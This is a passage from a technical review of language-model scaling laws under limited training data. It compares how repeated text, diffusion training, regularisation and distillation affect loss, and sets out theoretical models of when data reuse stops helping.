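The two limits add up inside the brackets, as in Chinchilla, but the outer power makes them interact. When A/N^ρ is large, the model is too small for the corpus and extra text barely changes the sum. When the model is large, the text term dominates and extra text matters more. The constant ρ controls how sharply the limiting factor switches from the model to the text. The form comes from a theory in which models learn separate skills one at a time. It closely resembles the formula that Videau and colleagues fitted to single-pass runs, with unique tokens in place of processed ones.

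The fitted law gives these losses:

| Parameters | Loss on 100M tokens | Loss on 400M tokens | Gain from four times the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72M | 3.60 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| 140M | 3.49 | 3.18 | 0.31 |
| 257M | 3.43 | 3.07 | 0.36 |
| 664M | 3.36 | 2.95 | 0.41 |
| 1.4B | 3.34 | 2.90 | 0.44 |

The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same runs, gives a gain of 0.35 for every model. It overstates the benefit for small models and understates it for large ones. A developer who estimates the gain from a new corpus with a small model will therefore underestimate the gain for a larger one if they assume the two are equal.

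SoftQ also predicted new results better than Chinchilla. When the researchers fitted both formulas to the three smaller corpora and predicted the losses on 400 million tokens, the typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for Chinchilla. The effective-data formula did about as badly as Chinchilla, with an error of 0.033. SoftQ also fitted the losses that Kim and colleagues had published for their regularised models more closely, with an error of 0.008 compared with 0.040 for Chinchilla.

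The fitted constants are much less stable than the predictions. The floor E was 0.31 when fitted to all 20 combinations, practically zero when fitted to the 15 on smaller corpora, and 2.44 when fitted to Kim's data. SoftQ describes how the gain varies within the range of the experiments, which end at 400 million tokens, but its floor is not a reliable estimate of the best loss that unlimited text could give.

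### Diffusion language models

Some researchers have proposed changing the training task so that repeated text stays useful for longer. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model instead trains on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learns to predict those from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several rounds. Because different tokens are hidden on each pass through the corpus, repeated text gives the model a somewhat different task each time.

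Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of C4. After a single pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had a much higher loss than the autoregressive model (10.65 against 7.07). With many passes, the best diffusion model reached a lower loss (3.55, after 500 epochs) than the best autoregressive model (3.71, after 50).

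Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to their runs and got a K_U of about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for autoregressive ones. They concluded that diffusion models can train on the same text for up to 100 epochs almost as if it were fresh. They estimated that on 100 million tokens, diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones only at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 16,000 times the compute of a single pass over that corpus with a model sized at 20 tokens per parameter. Each doubling of the corpus raises this threshold about 4.5-fold.

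In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal with larger corpora. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, drawn from corpora of 0.5 to 96 billion unique tokens. On benchmarks, a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion, and they base their claim of more than threefold data efficiency on this result. Autoregressive models did better when unique text was plentiful. Larger models reached the reversal after fewer epochs, because larger autoregressive models overfitted sooner.

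Diffusion models also overfit, but later than autoregressive models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that their held-out loss eventually rises with more epochs, and that this happens earlier in larger models and later with more unique text. It also reports that, for a given single-pass compute budget, diffusion models do best with two to five times as much text as autoregressive models.

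Both comparisons between the two kinds of model used a weight decay of 0.1, the setting that Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for autoregressive models on scarce text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reran the comparison on 100 million tokens with stronger decay. Its held-out losses were:

| Recipe | 140M parameters | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
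| Diffusion, decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With ordinary weight decay, diffusion models reach lower losses than autoregressive models at every size, as earlier studies found. With strong weight decay, the autoregressive models have slightly lower losses. The reported loss of a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so these small gaps do not show that diffusion is worse. The autoregressive models also needed far fewer epochs. At 257 million parameters, the strongly regularised autoregressive model trained for 16 epochs, while the diffusion model with ordinary weight decay took 483 to reach its higher loss.

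Weight decay may not account for all of the autoregressive models' improvement. The researchers also retuned these models' learning rate, which ended up 5 to 15 times higher than in the weakly regularised runs. They applied the stronger decay to the diffusion models but kept the other settings unchanged, so those models might improve further with separate tuning.

Evidence from a larger corpus supports the same conclusion. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks.

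| Recipe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, decay 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, random tokens hidden in the input | 48.0% |
| Autoregressive, decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Hiding random input tokens, without changing the prediction task, gave an autoregressive model nearly all the advantage of diffusion. Two standard forms of regularisation helped more. The plain autoregressive model's loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, but its benchmark scores did not fall until about 84. Ni and colleagues likewise report that a rising held-out loss need not mean worse benchmark scores, so the best number of epochs depends partly on whether a developer measures loss or benchmark scores.

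Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that neither hiding input tokens nor dropout in the attention layers stopped their autoregressive models from overfitting. Their test model had 0.7 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 5 in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, so it was much more prone to memorising its data. Training an autoregressive model to read the text in 16 different orders worked better and brought its loss close to a diffusion model's. So varying the training task reduces overfitting, but it competes with weight decay more than these studies first suggested.

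Random masking improves results even when weight decay is already strong. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* trained autoregressive models on each passage twice, once intact and once with up to half of its tokens hidden, and added the two losses with less weight on the second. This lowered the held-out loss by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest. The researchers estimate that, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. This gain is modest given that the method roughly doubles the compute per step.

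### Compute spent on new versions of the text

Compute can also generate more training text. Kim and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens.

The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, and the best single model of the same size as its members had 3.57. The distilled model reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement at one-eighth of its size. Distillation therefore removes one of the main objections to ensembles, that every member has to run each time someone uses the model.

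Less obviously, the teacher need not be better than a model the developer could already train. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text, a new model of the same size trained on the mixture beat its teacher and roughly matched 3.43, the limit for single models of unlimited size. Other studies have found that models get worse when they train on the output of earlier models, but the Stanford researchers attribute their success to keeping the original text in the mixture. They cite a theory that the new model acts like a small ensemble, in effect combining its own random starting weights with its teacher's.

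The teachers in these experiments had seen only the same 200 million tokens as the new models, so the whole improvement came from compute rather than outside knowledge. This makes distillation a cleaner test of how far compute can replace text than most work on synthetic data, where an existing language model rewrites documents. In 2026, several of the same Stanford researchers reported in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that training on more rephrased versions of whole documents lowered held-out loss on web text.

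Gains of that kind are harder to interpret if the rewriting model was trained on a much larger corpus. Paraphrasing a paragraph about a drug requires information about which terms are synonyms and which phrases usually go together, and the rewriting model may have learned this from text that the new model is never trained on. The paraphrase can pass on this information even if it adds no facts to the paragraph. If Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, rewrote a corpus of 200 million tokens, the new model would learn indirectly from a corpus 75,000 times larger than its own. Counting only the 200 million as unique tokens would attribute to compute some of the gain that came from the larger corpus.

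The largest data-efficiency figure from the Stanford group has a similar problem. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues continued training an already trained model on a collection of mathematical web text. An ensemble that repeated 4 billion tokens outperformed a standard run on all 73 billion, a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency that the abstract of the later conference version omits. The figure counts only the mathematical text, not the starting model's earlier training data. The result is useful to a developer who has a general model and little specialist text, but it does not show that compute can replace 94% of a corpus for a model trained from scratch.

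Paraphrasing can still be a good use of compute for a developer who has access to a strong rewriting model. To find out how much of the gain comes from compute, researchers would need to train the rewriting model on the same limited corpus, as in the distillation experiments, and compare it with one trained on more text.

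## Mathematical models with separate limits for data and compute

The formulas fitted to repetition experiments describe the results but do not explain why a second pass over a corpus is nearly as good as new text while a fiftieth is not. Some researchers have looked for an explanation in models simple enough to analyse mathematically, where the number of samples, training length and model size are separate variables. None of these models is a transformer, and several are forms of linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They are useful mainly for showing which assumptions about data produce the measured patterns.

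### Loss on fresh data plus the cost of reuse

Statisticians usually split held-out error into the error on the training data and the gap between the two. The split reveals little about a network that has memorised its training data, because the training error is then zero and the gap is the entire error. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, proposed another. They compared the real run with a twin that has the same design, settings and number of steps but receives new samples at every step:

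held-out error = held-out error of the fresh-data twin + gap caused by reuse

The equation is true by definition. In the terms used above for language models, the twin is the compute-matched baseline and the gap is the excess loss. For a given model, the twin's error depends only on how long it trains, so the number of unique samples affects only the gap.

Nakkiran and colleagues argued that the gap between training on repeated data and training on fresh data is small in practice, and tested this on image classification. The usual datasets had far too few images, so they used an image generator to make 6 million pictures resembling those in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They trained one network for 100 epochs on 50,000 of the pictures and an identical network for one epoch on 5 million. The two runs had similar held-out error for every network design they tested,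 even where the repeated run's training error was much lower than its held-out error. When they repeated the comparison with 500 randomly chosen networks, the two results were often within 3% of each other.

The claim applies only until the repeated run has nearly fitted its training images, which the researchers define as a training error of 1%. After that, the repeated run stops changing while the twin continues to improve.

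The framework fits the early epochs of language-model training, where a second pass gives nearly all the benefit of new text, but not the later ones. Training for a hundred epochs barely hurt the image networks, but language models trained on a fixed corpus often did worse after 16 epochs than after four. One likely reason is that a picture of a dog has one correct label, whereas many words could follow most passages of text. A language model that memorises the word that came next in one passage learns something that is often wrong elsewhere.

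### A linear model with three limits

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed a learner in which corpus size, training time and model size each set a separate limit on the loss. The target is a weighted sum of very many features. The model has N adjustable weights and receives only N random mixtures of those features as input. It trains by gradient descent on U samples for a time t, and its loss is the squared error.

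The features are numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and two power laws describe them. The strength of feature k (how much it varies in the data) falls as k^−b, and its contribution to the quantity being predicted falls as k^−a, with a greater than 1.

Suppose the model has learned the first k* features and none of the others. Its loss above the floor is the sum of the missing contributions, k^−a for every k beyond k*, which is roughly proportional to

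k*^−(a−1)

What remains is to find how many features each resource allows the model to learn. A model with N weights can represent about N features, and U samples can identify about U features, so k* grows in proportion to N or U, whichever is smaller. Time works differently. Gradient descent learns strong features quickly and weak ones slowly, and feature k takes a time proportional to k^b. After time t, the model has therefore learned about t^(1/b) features. Putting each k* into the expression above gives

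N^−(a−1) when text and time are plentiful

U^−(a−1) when the model is large and time is plentiful

t^−(a−1)/b when the model is large and text is plentiful

The exponent for time differs from the other two because later features take longer to learn. If b is greater than 1, a model trained ten times longer learns fewer than ten times as many features. In their simulations, Bordelon and colleagues used a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, which give exponents of 0.5 for model size and 0.4 for time. With these exponents, a model ten times larger has 68% less loss above the floor, and training ten times longer reduces that loss by 60%. The rule for model size and corpus size changes if a exceeds 2b + 1, but Bordelon and colleagues expect that to be rare in natural data.

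The compute-optimal split follows from the same balance as in the Chinchilla derivation. With compute proportional to N × t,

N ∝ C^(1/(1+b))

t ∝ C^(b/(1+b))

With b = 1.25, model size grows as C^0.44 and training time as C^0.56. Bordelon and colleagues noted that this agrees with the slightly unequal split from the original Chinchilla formula. But in the refit, model size grows as C^0.51, which corresponds to b of about 0.95, so the exponents for time and size may be nearly equal in language models.

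The theory also covers training on a fresh batch at every step. In that case U no longer limits the loss, which depends only on model size and training time, apart from some noise from small batches. If language models behave this way, the token term in the Chinchilla formula reflects too little training rather than too little text. That would explain why a second pass over the same text works almost as well as doubling the corpus.

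### When reuse stops helping

Early in training, the linear model learns from a finite dataset almost as it would from unlimited data. The difference between the two cases is proportional to 1/U at this stage and grows as the model revisits the same samples. With more samples, the training loss and the held-out loss take longer to diverge. The measured excess loss of language models also falls roughly as 1/U when model size and the number of epochs are fixed.

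The three limits give a rough estimate of when more training stops helping. Time is no longer the limit once t^(1/b) reaches U, or t = U^b. If the learning rate and batch size stay constant, time is proportional to the number of processed samples, D = RU, and the number of useful epochs grows as

R ∝ U^(b−1)

With b = 1.25, a dataset ten times larger supports 1.8 times as many epochs, while with b = 1 the number of epochs does not depend on dataset size.

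Larger models also learn faster in this theory, so they reach the limit set by the data sooner, which reproduces the finding that larger models need fewer epochs on a fixed corpus. In a simulation with 128 samples, enlarging the model had diminishing returns. Models with more weights than samples could push their training loss towards zero while their held-out loss levelled off. Bordelon and colleagues saw a related pattern in small transformers. On 100 million tokens of WikiText, wider models always did better before any text repeated, but with only 5 million tokens they could overfit.

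The theory's account of ensembles agrees less well with the language-model results. Averaging several models removes the errors that come from random starting weights, but not those that come from each model being too small. The theory therefore favours one larger model over several small ones with the same total compute. Kim and colleagues found that three moderately sized models beat a single model of any size when trained on 200 million tokens. The conditions differ, because the theoretical comparison assumes that greater size still helps, whereas Kim's single models had almost stopped improving with size.

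The theory's main weakness is that it assumes features are fixed before training, while real networks develop their own. Bordelon and colleagues measured a and b from the initial features of image networks. The theory predicted that loss would fall as C^−0.05, and a linearised version of the networks followed that trend. Networks that could change their features improved substantially faster. The theory can explain why the exponents for time and model size differ, but it does not give their values for a language model.

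### How many passes are as good as fresh data

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how large a fresh dataset would have to be for one pass to match R passes over U samples. This size is the quantity called U_eq above, and they call the ratio U_eq/U the effective reuse rate.

They write N for the dataset size and K for the number of epochs (U and R here), and this notation has caused a misunderstanding. Qin and colleagues describe the result as a reuse rate that grows with model size, but the theorems concern the number of samples.

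The main theorem covers linear regression with d features and noisy labels, and it assumes that every feature varies appreciably in the data. The learning rate stays constant during a run, at the best value for that run's length. The loss above the floor then has three sources:

- the model has not finished learning, which a higher learning rate or more steps reduces;
- each step reacts to the noise in its own samples, which a higher learning rate makes worse;
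- the dataset as a whole contains noise, which more passes cannot remove because the same errors return each time.

The best learning rate balances the first two and is proportional to log(D)/D. What remains is approximately

loss above the floor ≈ c₁ × log(D)/D + c₂/U

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the noise and the features. After one pass, D equals U and the first term is larger by a factor of about log U. More epochs shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged. So as long as R is much smaller than log U, repeated samples are almost as good as fresh ones, and U_eq/U is close to R. Once R is much larger than log U, the second term dominates, and U_eq/U levels off at a value proportional to log U. If all the features are equally strong, that ceiling is a quarter of the natural logarithm of U, so a tenfold larger dataset raises it by only about 0.6.

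This growth depends on the constant learning rate. If the learning rate decays during training, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the lowest achievable loss. Yan and colleagues show that the reuse rate then has an upper bound set by the ratio of the strongest to the weakest feature, whatever the size of the dataset. Since developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, the theorem for constant learning rates only weakly supports a general rule that larger corpora tolerate more epochs.

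Another of their models resembles language more closely. Each sample contains one feature, and feature i appears with frequency i^−p, as in Zipf's law, which describes how the frequency of a word falls with its rank. The feature's importance, which affects both its share of the loss and how fast the model learns it, falls as i^−q. There is no label noise. (Yan and colleagues write a − b for p and b for q.)

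A heuristic argument gives the same exponents as their theorem. The model learns feature i once its frequency times its importance times D is large enough, so training on D samples covers features up to about D^(1/(p+q)). But a feature has to appear in the dataset before the model can learn it at all, and U samples contain features up to about U^(1/p). The loss from missing features beyond i is proportional to i^−(p+q−1). It therefore falls as

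D^−(p+q−1)/(p+q) for few epochs

U^−(p+q−1)/p for many epochs

The change comes when the two ranges of features are equal, at about U^(q/p) epochs. Until then, repetition helps because the dataset contains rare features that the model has seen but not yet fully learned. In simulations with p = 3.5 and q = 1, the ceiling on the reuse rate grew as U^0.279, close to the predicted 0.286. Multiplying the number of samples by ten therefore almost doubles the number of useful epochs.

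A 2025 analysis by Lin and colleagues also studied linear regression with reused data. According to Yan and colleagues, it found that when the number of passes is below some power of the dataset size, the loss is of the same order as after one pass with the same number of steps. Losses of the same order can differ by a constant factor, so the result would still hold if each repeated sample were worth only half a fresh one. Yan and colleagues' result is sharper, because the ratio of U_eq to D approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

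Neither of Yan's models can overfit as language models do. Their predicted loss levels off with more epochs but does not rise, provided the learning rate suits the length of the run.

### A test on a language model

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the ceiling also rises with corpus size in a transformer. They trained a model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on each of five corpora, from 200 million to 2 billion tokens of DCLM, and once on 200 billion fresh tokens. They kept the learning rate constant, as in the theory, so a snapshot of the long fresh run is equivalent to a shorter finished run and is easy to use for comparison.

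U_eq/U stayed close to R for about five epochs on these corpora. To locate the point where repetition begins to lose value, the researchers recorded when U_eq/U had fallen to 75% of R. This happened after approximately

0.80 × log U + 5.21

epochs, with U in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, that is 3.9 epochs for the smallest corpus and 5.8 for the largest. The trend is clear, but it covers only a tenfold range of corpus sizes and one model.

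Chai and Xiong's half-value epoch counts also fit this pattern, since they rise with tokens per parameter. In the fit by Qin and colleagues, however, the ceiling on the value of repetition falls by about 62% when the corpus becomes ten times larger and model size stays fixed. Part of the conflict may come from their use of a decaying learning rate, since Yan's own analysis shows that decay can remove the growth of the ceiling. Another possible cause is that they inferred the value of repeated text from a fitted formula.

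### Skills used at different frequencies

Another theory starts from what a model learns instead of how it trains. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta. The network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Eric Michaud developed the argument further in 2026, and it gives separate scaling exponents for model size and amount of training text.

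Number the skills by how often text calls for them, and suppose that skill k is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α). Suppose also that lacking a skill adds a fixed amount to the loss on each token that needs it. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss above the floor proportional to the sum of k^−(1+α) over all later skills, or

n^−α

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with plentiful text learns a number of skills proportional to N, and its loss above the floor falls as

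N^−α

With a very large model, text is the limit. Suppose that a skill takes some fixed number of examples to learn, say 100. A skill needed once in 10 million tokens then takes a corpus of a billion tokens. More generally, skill k appears in the corpus about U × k^−(1+α) times, so the rarest skill that appears often enough is number n ∝ U^(1/(1+α)). Putting this into n^−α gives

U^−α/(1+α)

The exponent for text is always smaller than the exponent for model size, α. If α is 0.35, the exponent for text is 0.26, so a model ten times larger lowers the loss above the floor by 55%, while ten times as much text lowers it by 45%. Adding text helps less because each new skill is rarer than the last but needs the same number of parameters.

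*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) obtains the same pair of exponents in one of several regimes, and credits the exponent for text to a 2021 model by Hutter. In its account, however, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

When both resources are finite, the number of skills a model learns is the smaller of the two limits. Extra text therefore helps a model a great deal if it has room for more skills, and otherwise not at all. This reproduces the finding that more text helps larger models more. However, the switch between the limits is too abrupt. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* found that its SoftQ law, which smooths the switch, fitted the measured losses better than the sharp version.

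### Whether repeated examples count

The quanta argument doesn't specify whether the examples of a skill have to be different. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) derives an exponent for training steps by assuming that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In the notation above, this exponent is α/(1+α), the same as for text. The two versions agree for a single pass, where steps and text increase together, but not for several epochs. If every example counts, including repeats, D replaces the corpus size U in the argument, and repeated text is as good as new text. Repeated text doesn't help if only new examples count.

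Yan's model with Zipf frequencies lies between the two. Setting p to 1 + α and letting q approach 0 gives the quanta exponent for text, and the number of useful epochs no longer grows with the corpus. With a larger q, rare features are also slow to learn, so a model has to see the same examples several times. In these theories, the benefit of repetition depends on how much a model still has to learn from an example after seeing it once, so a theory in which a model learns everything in one pass cannot explain why the second epoch works so well.

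In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence for step-like learning. They trained language models in more than 110 runs, with 290 million to 6 billion parameters and 1 billion to 300 billion tokens, and tracked the loss on individual tokens in held-out text. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped within a limited interval, and then levelled off. The drop came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. The times of these drops followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

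From this distribution of times and one typical shape for the drop, Wang and colleagues could reconstruct how fast the average loss fell with more training steps, more data or a larger model. They also gave extra weight to samples whose tokens the model was about to learn, which made the held-out loss fall 11% faster. The results support the idea that a smooth power law can arise from many separate drops. The experiments did not identify the skills behind the drops or vary the number of passes over a fixed corpus.

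### Predicted and measured exponents

The theories differ most clearly in how they relate the exponents for model size, text and training time.

| Theory | Model size, with ample text and time | Unique text, with unlimited training | Training time, with ample text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues | a − 1 | a − 1 | (a − 1)/b |
| Yan and colleagues, Zipf frequencies | – | (p + q − 1)/p | (p + q − 1)/(p + q) |
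| Quanta | α | α/(1 + α) | α/(1 + α) |

The corrected Chinchilla fit has an exponent of 0.348 for model size. If this is α, the quanta argument predicts an exponent of 0.26 for text. The fit's measured exponent for fresh tokens is 0.366, a poor match. Kim and colleagues provide a fairer test because they tuned each run on a fixed corpus without a compute limit. Their exponents for text were 0.23 to 0.24, close to the prediction. Bordelon's theory fits these numbers less well because it predicts equal exponents for model size and text. But the figures come from different corpora and training recipes, and each depends on the fitted floor, so the agreement with the quanta argument could be a coincidence.

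Simple exponents also don't capture the harm from repeating data too many times. The quanta argument can't explain this harm because, under its assumptions, a model never loses a skill or learns a false one. Bordelon's full equations allow held-out loss to reach a minimum and then rise, but only for a linear model with fixed features.

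## Predicting the gain from a larger corpus

Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters, a corpus of 20N unique tokens (the Chinchilla ratio) and ten times the compute needed for a single pass. The developer can either train on this corpus for ten passes or collect a corpus ten times larger and train on it for one. Both runs process 200N tokens and take 1,200N² operations. They differ only in the amount of unique text, so the difference between their losses is the gain from the larger corpus.

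Training a model of 600 million parameters takes 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations whether it makes ten passes over 12 billion tokens or one pass over 120 billion. Compute budgets like this are common because developers often overtrain small models to keep running costs low.

Single-pass laws such as the Chinchilla formula treat repeated text as new text, so they predict no gain from a larger corpus when the training budget is fixed. They would predict this even if the smaller corpus were a single paragraph repeated to fill the budget.

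### Ten passes measured in corpora

The laws fitted to runs with repeated text can estimate how many corpora of 20N new tokens a model would have to train on, in a single pass, to reach the same loss as the ten passes. A value of ten would mean that repeated text is as good as new text, and a value of one would mean that the nine extra passes did not help.

The effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues has one constant for repetition, K_U = 15.39. Nine extra passes over a corpus add the equivalent of 15.39 × (1 − e^(−9/15.39)), or 6.8, corpora of new data. Including the first pass, the total is 7.8. The other estimates of K_U range from 7.8 to 38.7, which would put the total for ten passes between 6.3 and 9.0 corpora.

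Chai and Xiong measured the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one. At 200 processed tokens per parameter, their fit gives 2.7 × 200^0.24, or 9.6 epochs. Ten epochs are therefore worth about 5.5 corpora of fresh data, counting the first pass as one corpus and each of the nine repeats as half. At eight or more epochs, the value of a repeated token differed by at most 0.10 between the five model sizes, which amounts to less than one corpus over nine repeats.

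In Qin and colleagues' law, K_U falls as models and corpora grow. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, K_U is 4.0 for a model with 600 million parameters, 2.1 for one with 3 billion and 0.57 for one with 70 billion. The table shows how many corpora the ten passes are worth under each law.

| Law | 600M parameters | 3B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats count as fresh text | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Constant K_U | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
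| Half-value epoch count | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| K_U that falls with size | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The three repetition laws roughly agree for small models. The 600-million-parameter case is at the edge of what Qin and colleagues trained. The half-value rule comes from models of up to 361 million parameters, but the budgets and epoch counts used to train them cover this case.

The other two columns are much weaker evidence, especially in the last row. A 3-billion-parameter model is five times the size of the largest model that Qin and colleagues trained, and a 70-billion-parameter model is 117 times the size. Their power law for K_U has no lower limit, so if it held at every scale, repeated text would be useless to a large enough model. One measurement beyond their range contradicts the trend. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs, which the law predicts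 is equivalent to 2.7 corpora, but the measured losses imply about 3.5.

Qin and colleagues also tested how well their law extrapolates within the range of their own experiments. They fitted it only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times the size of the larger one. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, or 0.2 nats on a loss of 2.5. Part of that would cancel in a comparison between two runs of the same model, but the error is still large relative to the differences of interest.

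### The gain in loss

The next table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula as the loss curve for fresh text, which converts corpus size into nats. The second column shows the gain a single-pass experiment would measure from training on ten corpora instead of one. The other columns show how much of that gain new text would still provide after ten passes over the old corpus.

| Model | Ten corpora against one, single pass | Left for new text: constant K_U | Half-value count | K_U that falls with size |
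|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 0.244 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| 3B | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 70B | 0.043 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

At 600 million parameters, new text accounts for 7% to 25% of the apparent benefit of a larger corpus, and repeating existing text could provide the rest. At 70 billion parameters, the range is 7% to 73%, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

The figures in nats depend on both the loss curve and the repetition law. With the constants that Qin and colleagues fitted to their own fresh-text runs, the figure of 0.061 nats becomes 0.10. The Chinchilla curve is also steeper than the one Chai and Xiong measured. It predicts a gain of 0.42 nats when a corpus grows from 1 billion to 4 billion tokens, but their runs gained about 0.20 with 59 million parameters and 0.32 with 1 billion parameters.

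Other laws express the effect of repeating data directly as an increase in loss. The ten-pass case has nine extra epochs and 20 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 9/20, or 0.45. The conversion in the table's first row uses four bytes per token.

| Law | 600M | 3B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss from z | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| One-constant penalty (Lovelace and colleagues) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
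| Four-constant penalty (Lovelace and colleagues) | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.21 |

The two rules that Chai and Xiong fitted to the same grid give different predictions for large models. Under the half-value rule, the value of a repeated token is constant, so the extra loss from repetition shrinks along with the gain from fresh text. Under the excess-loss rule, the extra loss stays at 0.024 nats while the gain from fresh text shrinks to 0.043 nats at 70 billion parameters. At that size, new text supplies about a fifth of the gain under the first rule and more than half under the second. Both rules fit the small models well, and only larger runs could decide between them.

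The four-constant penalty gives the most extreme forecast. At 70 billion parameters it exceeds the whole token penalty of a single pass (0.075 nats), so the law predicts that ten passes would leave the model worse than one. Because the law overstated the harm threefold in the 8.7-billion-parameter run, its forecast for a model eight times larger deserves little weight.

Kaplan's 2020 joint law includes the number of unique tokens but not the number of passes over them, because the runs used to fit it continued until the loss stopped falling. For a model with 600 million parameters, it predicts a loss of 2.48 on 12 billion tokens and 2.42 on 120 billion. This gain of 0.06 is close to the highest of the newer estimates for that model size, although the 2020 training recipe was very different.

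### When the model can grow too

Comparing runs at a fixed model size favours the larger corpus. A developer who can also change the model's size can make better use of ten times the compute. Under the square-root rule, the model's size and the number of processed tokens both grow by a factor of 3.2. The 600-million-parameter model grows to 1.9 billion parameters and processes 38 billion tokens instead of 120 billion. All four runs below take 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations. Their losses come from the corrected Chinchilla formula, and the ranges in the first and third rows reflect the different laws for repeated text.

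| Model | Training text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | Ten passes over 12B tokens | 2.45–2.49 |
| 600M | One pass over 120B tokens | 2.43 |
| 1.9B | 3.2 passes over 12B tokens | 2.39–2.40 |
| 1.9B | One pass over 38B tokens | 2.38 |

The larger model trained on the old corpus beats the smaller model trained on ten times as much text. Once the model is larger, new text lowers the loss by only another 0.005 to 0.018 nats, and two-thirds of the tenfold corpus would go unused. The comparison is closer at 70 billion parameters. The larger model on the old corpus has a predicted loss of 1.922 if K_U is constant and 1.936 if K_U falls with model size, against 1.931 for the original model on ten times the text.

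These losses are based on the assumption that the penalties for model size and text add together. The experiments that found larger models gaining more from extra text suggest that the sum understates what the 1.9-billion-parameter model would gain. The larger model also costs about three times as much to run for every user. A tenfold corpus is therefore most useful to developers who have compute to spare but want a small model that is cheap to run, because they cannot use the spare compute to train a larger one.

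### How much more text exists

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text useful for training was about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained them far past the compute-optimal point. Llama 3.1 405B trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A corpus ten times that size would take about half the stock, and one a hundred times that size would need about five times the stock. They estimated that text on the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year, and at that rate it would take about 24 years to grow tenfold.

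The 300 trillion figure is an effective stock, adjusted for quality and repetition, so it already includes some of the benefit of training on text more than once. Multiplying it by 5.5 or 7.8 would count that benefit twice.

The more tokens developers use per parameter, the smaller the model at which text runs out. At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock would be enough for a single pass by a model of 15 trillion parameters, and at 200, for one of 1.5 trillion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) write that developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text to reduce running costs. At 100 times, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, the stock would be enough only for a model of 150 billion parameters.

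Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, an August news report, cites Epoch AI for the claim that high-quality public text could run out within six years. That means by 2032, the latest year in the range Epoch AI gave in 2024, so the report appears to repeat the earlier projection.

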